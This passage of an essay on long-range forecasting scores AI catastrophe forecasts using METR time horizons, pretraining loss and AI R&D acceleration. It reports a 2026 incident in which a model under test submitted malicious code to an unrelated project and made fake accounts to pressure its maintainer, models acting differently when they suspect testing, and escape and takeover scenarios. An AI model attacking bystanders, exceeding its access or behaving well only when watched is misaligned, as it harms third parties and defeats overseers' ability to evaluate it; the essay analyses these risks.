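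That is good evidence for the check on measured drivers, as long as someone has measured the driver. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The world average was then rising by about 0.3 years annually, and it never sped up as he expected. A correct trend can also lead to a wrong conclusion. The futurist Patrick Dixon correctly foresaw that phone lines would get much cheaper, but his inference that homes would therefore have many of them was only a guess about behaviour.

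Scores like these depend heavily on who does the scoring. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, while a strict reading of the same list of predictions gives 7%. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky grades science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov more leniently than most strict scorers do, and finds that they made mistakes but were not guessing blindly. He concedes that no clear numerical line separates a fine record from a bad one.

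Precise wording removes some of this trouble. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* contrasts a 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3% too high, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score the second without deciding what counts as reliable. The essay, by the funder that commissioned Mullins's study, concludes that old forecasting exercises can teach us little. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple alternative method to compare their forecasts with. Hardly any study could establish what caused a forecast to succeed. For example, people may use trends mainly for quantities that are easy to predict anyway, in which case the method deserves less credit than it gets.

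Measured drivers have the most support, from several collections of forecasts. Short horizons also have a good deal of support, at least for the first ten years. Forecasts need precise, dated claims to be scored, but no study here shows that such claims improve accuracy. Checking for feedbacks and unproven steps best separated the good forecasts from the bad among the eight, but these two checks have almost no outside support because none of the studies recorded either feature. Researchers could test them fairly easily by having people rate Mullins's 423 forecasts on both checks without knowing how the forecasts turned out. Some raters would recognize famous cases, but most of the forecasts are obscure.

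### Can we recognise a sound warning?

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy tried to judge warnings partly by the people who give them. In their book *Warnings* (2017), a Cassandra is someone who correctly foresees a disaster and is ignored, like the prophetess in Greek myth. Their cases, as Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, include an accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and a scientist who warned that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a storm like Hurricane Katrina. They used such cases to derive the Cassandra coefficient, a set of 24 criteria covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person who gives the warning and the critics.

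In Clarke and Eddy's book *Warnings*, a promising Cassandra is a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible. Other criteria cover why officials may reject a warning, which may be because nothing like the predicted event has happened before, they lack the expertise to follow the warning, nobody is clearly in charge, or the expert is unpleasant to deal with. Garber (2017), in a review also titled *Warnings*, notes that Clarke and Eddy offer no formula and want an analyst to weigh the criteria by judgment.

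Many of these criteria help explain why people ignore a warning, which is a different question from whether it is true. An unpleasant expert can be wrong, and officials who don't understand an argument will reject it whether it is good or bad. "It has never happened" can be a lazy excuse, but it was a sensible reply to Snow's claim that a bomb was certain to go off within ten years.

The personal criteria would not have separated Ehrlich from Szilard either. Ehrlich was a trained biologist with plenty of data and a strong sense of duty, but the famines he predicted did not happen. Szilard, who was right, had no data for his central claim in 1933.

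Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied the coefficient to the Madoff fraud, one of the book's own cases. The person giving the warning scored high and the decision-makers moderate, but the warning and its critics both scored low. The reviewer, a professional investor, concluded that the method would have given the Madoff warnings a somewhat low priority, and suspected that Clarke and Eddy would have scored the case differently. If two careful readers can score a known fraud differently, the method will not settle an argument about the future. The reviewer also started scoring other warnings, including the joke that "dihydrogen monoxide" (water) is dangerous, and got "a firm 'maybe'" each time.

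A deeper problem is that Clarke and Eddy started mostly from warnings that came true. To tell whether a trait marks a sound warning, they would also have to count how often it appears in false ones, but their book gives little space to failed warnings such as *The Population Bomb*. A reader of Clarke's article pointed out that someone who predicted a severe downturn in every major city would be right about a few and still deserve no attention. Bayesian Investor makes the same point about the analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, since thousands of equally competent people are always warning about some company.

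MIT News quotes Clarke as saying that Cassandras repeatedly gave their data to other experts and asked them to prove it wrong, and that none could. This observation is more useful than his others because it concerns the argument as well as the person. It comes from the Cassandras' own accounts, and a warning can survive criticism simply because nobody has the data to refute it. But asking other experts to refute a warning can expose a false alarm before the disaster is due, as Hans Bethe's check did with Edward Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

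## How AI forecasts fare on the same checks

The case that AI could cause a catastrophe is a chain of five forecasts: AI's capabilities keep rising quickly, AI takes over much of the research that improves AI, some of the resulting systems pursue harmful aims, people fail to contain them, and the outcome is catastrophic. People often argue about all five together, although the evidence is far better for the first than for the last.

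| Forecast | Measured driver | Short horizon | Feedbacks accounted for | Few unproven steps | Specific dated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities keep rising at about the present rate through 2027 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| AI can replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Some advanced systems pursue harmful aims | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | No |
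| People fail to contain them | No | – | Partly | No | No |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Every AI forecast gets a Partly for feedbacks because forecasters discuss them at length but have measured few of them. The last two forecasts in the chain get a No for unproven steps, and the three historical forecasts with that mark all failed. But Ehrlich and the fusion planners predicted that something would happen, while most experts give an AI catastrophe a fairly low probability. Unproven steps are a reason to assign a low probability, but they don't rule out a catastrophe.

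### How long a task can AI do?

The best-known measure of AI capabilities comes from the testing group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system completes with a given probability. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each AI system try every task six times. It then fits a curve that can be written as

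chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of 75 minutes and a 99% horizon of three minutes. METR doesn't report the 99% horizon, because measuring it would take far more tasks.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In a January 2026 note, one of the measure's main authors reported that they had grown about sixfold in nine months (METR, 2026). That is a doubling every 3.5 months, whereas the old trend would have given only 2.4-fold growth. Last month METR added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing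 exponentially. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for a speed-up in four measures of its own and found one in three of them, at about the time that companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

The growth rate is more certain than the level, as it was with COVID-19. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, but the 95% range ran from under two hours to over twenty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

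Some doublings are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to the January note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen.

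### A second curve, and why it bends

Companies build a language model by first training it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Researchers call this pretraining, and they measure the model's errors by its loss:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this number, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to that record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that typically gave the right token a 50% chance would give it 51% after a year at the old pace and 58% after a year at the new one.

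This does not mean that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. METR's researchers discussed in a 5 December note why the loss breaks its trend while two capability indexes do not. Their tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output.

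The break may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set was small. Because there is less than a year of data after the break, a forecaster should give the new slope much less weight than METR's task lengths.

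### Who saw it coming?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and specialists had given them about 25%. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%, and an AI reached that standard in July 2025.

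Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored a later set of forecasts, including his own. Most of the figures in the table come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
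| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters and still underestimated it badly on the two tests. He thinks this was partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a forecast between the fast trend and the slow one. By contrast, he now suspects that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of this year was too high.

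Many famous forecasts erred the other way, expecting advances too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five prominent predictions by August, and four had missed. Geoffrey Hinton expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic reported that the share of its own code written by its model Claude passed 90% in September 2026.

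These records are compatible because the site tracks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme, while Todd mostly looks at panels of forecasters. He also concludes that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, was also too fast, but not by much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of its pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%.

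### Marcus's trillion-pound baby

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, compares people who extrapolate AI trends to a parent who extrapolates a baby's growth. If an eight-pound baby doubles its weight in three months and keeps doubling at that rate, it will weigh more than a trillion pounds before its tenth birthday. Marcus calls this the "trillion pound baby" fallacy.

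Marcus is right that no such trend lasts forever. We know a baby will stop growing, and roughly what it will weigh as an adult, because billions of people have grown up before. Nobody has seen an AI trend of this kind end, so we can't use the comparison to estimate when this one will. Forecasters who expected it to end soon have done badly. According to Todd, Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics in July 2025.

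One AI trend did flatten. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who predicted that simply making models larger would stop producing gains could have claimed success in 2025. But companies found other ways to improve their models in the meantime, and then pretraining improved again.

The best current evidence for caution comes from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's AI use. The extrapolation gives September's best systems a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

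Naam's largest ratios exaggerate the problem. In October, Todd thought METR's 80% horizon was on track for only about 6 hours by the end of the year. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Real requests are also sometimes impossible or unclear, and if a quarter of them are, no system can succeed on 80% of them. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, and impossible requests could explain this only if they became more common.

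METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised. In November he, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked automatically and its performance on open-ended work. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

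### What a correct capability forecast is worth

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the five steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened:

P = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

If the first step turns out to be true, p1 becomes 1 and P rises by a factor of 1/p1. Someone who had given rapid progress a 60% chance should raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.2%, or from 20% to 33%. The skeptics and concerned experts who debated in 2023 already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely this century, so their estimates should rise by only about a ninth.

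Early arrival matters more, because it leaves people less time to prepare. The median estimates in this year's Forecasting Research Institute survey put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. That increase is substantial, but a catastrophe is still unlikely by these estimates, even with rapid progress.

The institute's check of its 2022 tournament found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how much existential risk they expected. That gives little reason to trust proponents about the rest of their forecasts because they predicted fast progress. Ehrlich was also right about population growth but wrong about what it would cause. Even the pretraining curve is only loosely linked to particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point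 on OpenAI's curve.

### When AI improves AI

This autumn, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data to assess how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way.

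The report led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to expect much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration to calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now think that during 2027 a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast gets only a Partly for specificity, because no company is likely to face that choice.

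There is a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. In a recent comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason. Anthropic's speed-up came a year or so later and looks similar, so it could be the same one-time gain arriving late, with little help from AI researchers. Outsiders can't easily tell, because METR relied most on the redacted evidence.

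Even if AI is doing much of the work, progress need not keep accelerating. Each improvement gives AI researchers more ability, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

total time = d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

Starting from a doubling time of four months, ten doublings would take a time horizon from one working day to about four working years.

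| q | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 26 months |
| 1 (steady exponential growth) | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 64 months |
| 1.2 | 104 months |

When q is below 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Von Foerster's population curve is roughly the case where q is 0.5. A q of 0.9 is hard to tell from 1.1 in early data, because the first three doublings take 10.8 months at 0.9 and 13.2 months at 1.1. METR's January note makes the same point about the AI Futures Project's model at the time. Changing a similar parameter in that model moved the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

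Tom Davidson, who studies this question at the research group Forethought, breaks the loop into stages. More capable AI adds research labour, which increases the total research effort, which makes AI more capable again. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could slow them down later, though doubling the pace hasn't been enough to cause one. Some methods also work well only in very large models, so AI researchers could not discover them without a lot of computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson judges this second obstacle to be real but probably small.

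### Has anything slowed AI down?

Skeptics' best argument from COVID-19 and *The Population Bomb* was that growth provokes responses. Several candidates for AI are already visible.

**Chips and energy.** So far, the memory chip shortage has mostly affected buyers outside AI. The market research firm IDC reports that AI takes about half of memory chip capacity, and expects this to raise smartphone prices by about 29% this year. American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in November. Such restrictions could limit computing power in a few years, but they have no visible effect on current models.

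**Money** has sped AI up. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public last month, while the American fusion programme received $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars over two decades. Investors could still lose patience. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in October and November, and the company is losing billions of dollars a quarter.

**Training data.** Many people expected companies to run out of good text. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's figures rule out a plateau so far. In the years when its pretraining loss hardly improved, OpenAI progressed through reinforcement learning instead. Julian Simon counted on this kind of substitution in his bet with Ehrlich. Skeptics usually cite Simon against warnings of doom, but in this case substitution kept AI growing.

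**Slow adoption** has limited AI's effects more than its capabilities. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and has had no large effect on employment or economic output, as most forecasters expected. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect slow adoption to keep limiting AI's effects, and they are probably right about hospitals and law firms. But AI companies can use their own models as soon as the models work, so the forecast that AI will automate AI research depends much less on how quickly others adopt AI.

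**Regulation.** Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI are before members of the US Congress, according to the news site Transformer, but none has become law. Most measures in one of them wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If horizons double every four months, they will grow about 23-fold in that time. The American companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of this month, but the commitment is voluntary and doesn't limit capabilities.

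**Pauses by laboratories.** OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. If capabilities double every four months, stopping all progress for 11 days would leave them about 6% lower than otherwise, too little to show up in METR's data.

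Pachocki has proposed longer pauses, in which companies agree on levels of loss that none will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) replied for Anthropic that he is eager to work on shared measures, but that loss alone has drawbacks as a limit. One is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, so companies could stay within the limit and still build much more capable systems. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) adds that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and makes the two companies' figures hard to compare.

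None of these responses has measurably slowed the growth of AI's capabilities. Regulation and agreed limits most resemble the caution that slowed COVID-19, because people would adopt them in response to the danger itself. But people became cautious because the virus was killing people in cities around the world, and the public has had much less to react to with AI.

### What the July incident showed

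In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers separately asked the model whether such an attack would be harmful, it often said yes. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

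The incident is good evidence for part of the third forecast. A leading model was willing to harm a bystander to get a task done, despite having the knowledge that this was harmful. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict how it will act. This was not an isolated case. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to OpenAI's report of a breach of its research infrastructure during tests of its models, also in July.

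The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The model was working on a task people had set, and nothing in the institute's account suggests it had a lasting aim of its own or a plan to gain power. The attack was conspicuous enough that people found it. Users normally get the model with its safeguards on, so the replays do not show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 40% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it starts to suspect a test half the time, the measured rate falls to 20% although its behaviour in real situations has not changed. Better training could produce the same fall. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested and the main current methods of checking their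 aims to become less reliable. The third forecast gets a Partly for its measured driver because researchers have observed harmful behaviour but can't yet measure how common it is outside tests.

### From bad behaviour to catastrophe

People have so far contained every known incident of this kind. After its model reached the internet, OpenAI cut live internet access from its most advanced training, and it says it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Skeptics can cite this as a counteracting feedback that works. Proponents can answer that the first barrier failed and that people noticed because the system was not good at hiding.

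Both readings are fair, and the incidents do not settle whether people will contain more capable systems. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to instill the aims they intend in an AI that could replace their researchers. This is an informed judgement from people who follow the field closely, but nobody has measured how often containment fails or how that rate is changing. Skeptics said that finding an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down would shift their views, and the incidents also fall well short of that.

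There is even less evidence for the last step, in which an AI that has escaped control kills hundreds of millions of people while governments and armies try to stop it. Proponents have suggested routes such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure, but nobody has demonstrated that an AI could carry out such a plan from start to finish. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't help skeptics much, though. By the method used earlier for nuclear war, the four years without one since ChatGPT appeared rule out only a constant yearly risk above about 53%, and proponents expect the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet.

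### Which precedent fits which step

The closest match to forecasts of rising AI capabilities is the spread of COVID-19 outside China in March 2020. Extending the measured doubling time gave accurate forecasts for a few doublings but was badly wrong a month later. Ehrlich's population forecast stayed accurate for much longer, but it was based on children who had already been born, and AI forecasters have nothing as reliable to base theirs on.

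The case of AI improving AI most resembles von Foerster's equation, which fitted past population growth well but failed once people had fewer children. Fermi's reactor is also a useful comparison because the result depended on whether a single number was slightly above or below a threshold. Fermi had measured that number, while AI researchers are still trying to estimate the equivalent one for AI.

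Our knowledge of harmful aims in AI systems is at about the stage nuclear physics had reached in January 1939. Physicists knew then that uranium splits but not how many neutrons this releases, so they could not say whether a chain reaction would follow. We know that advanced AI systems sometimes attack bystanders, but not whether this becomes more or less common as the systems improve. Szilard and Fermi settled the neutron question with a few weeks' work. The AI question will be harder to settle because AI systems, unlike uranium, can behave differently when they are being tested.

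AI containment most resembles the handling of nuclear accidents and false alarms, in which switches, cross-checks and individual judgement stopped a series of errors. That record shows that safeguards can work for decades, but a capable AI system, unlike a faulty bomb, might look for a way around them.

No precedent fits the final step. Ehrlich's predicted famines are the closest in form, because they also required both a growing pressure and a failure to respond. But farmers and governments did respond, and no adversary was trying to stop them. The fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone was as extreme as any fear about AI, but physicists could largely dismiss it by calculation because they knew how hot air loses energy. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to support or rule out the final step.
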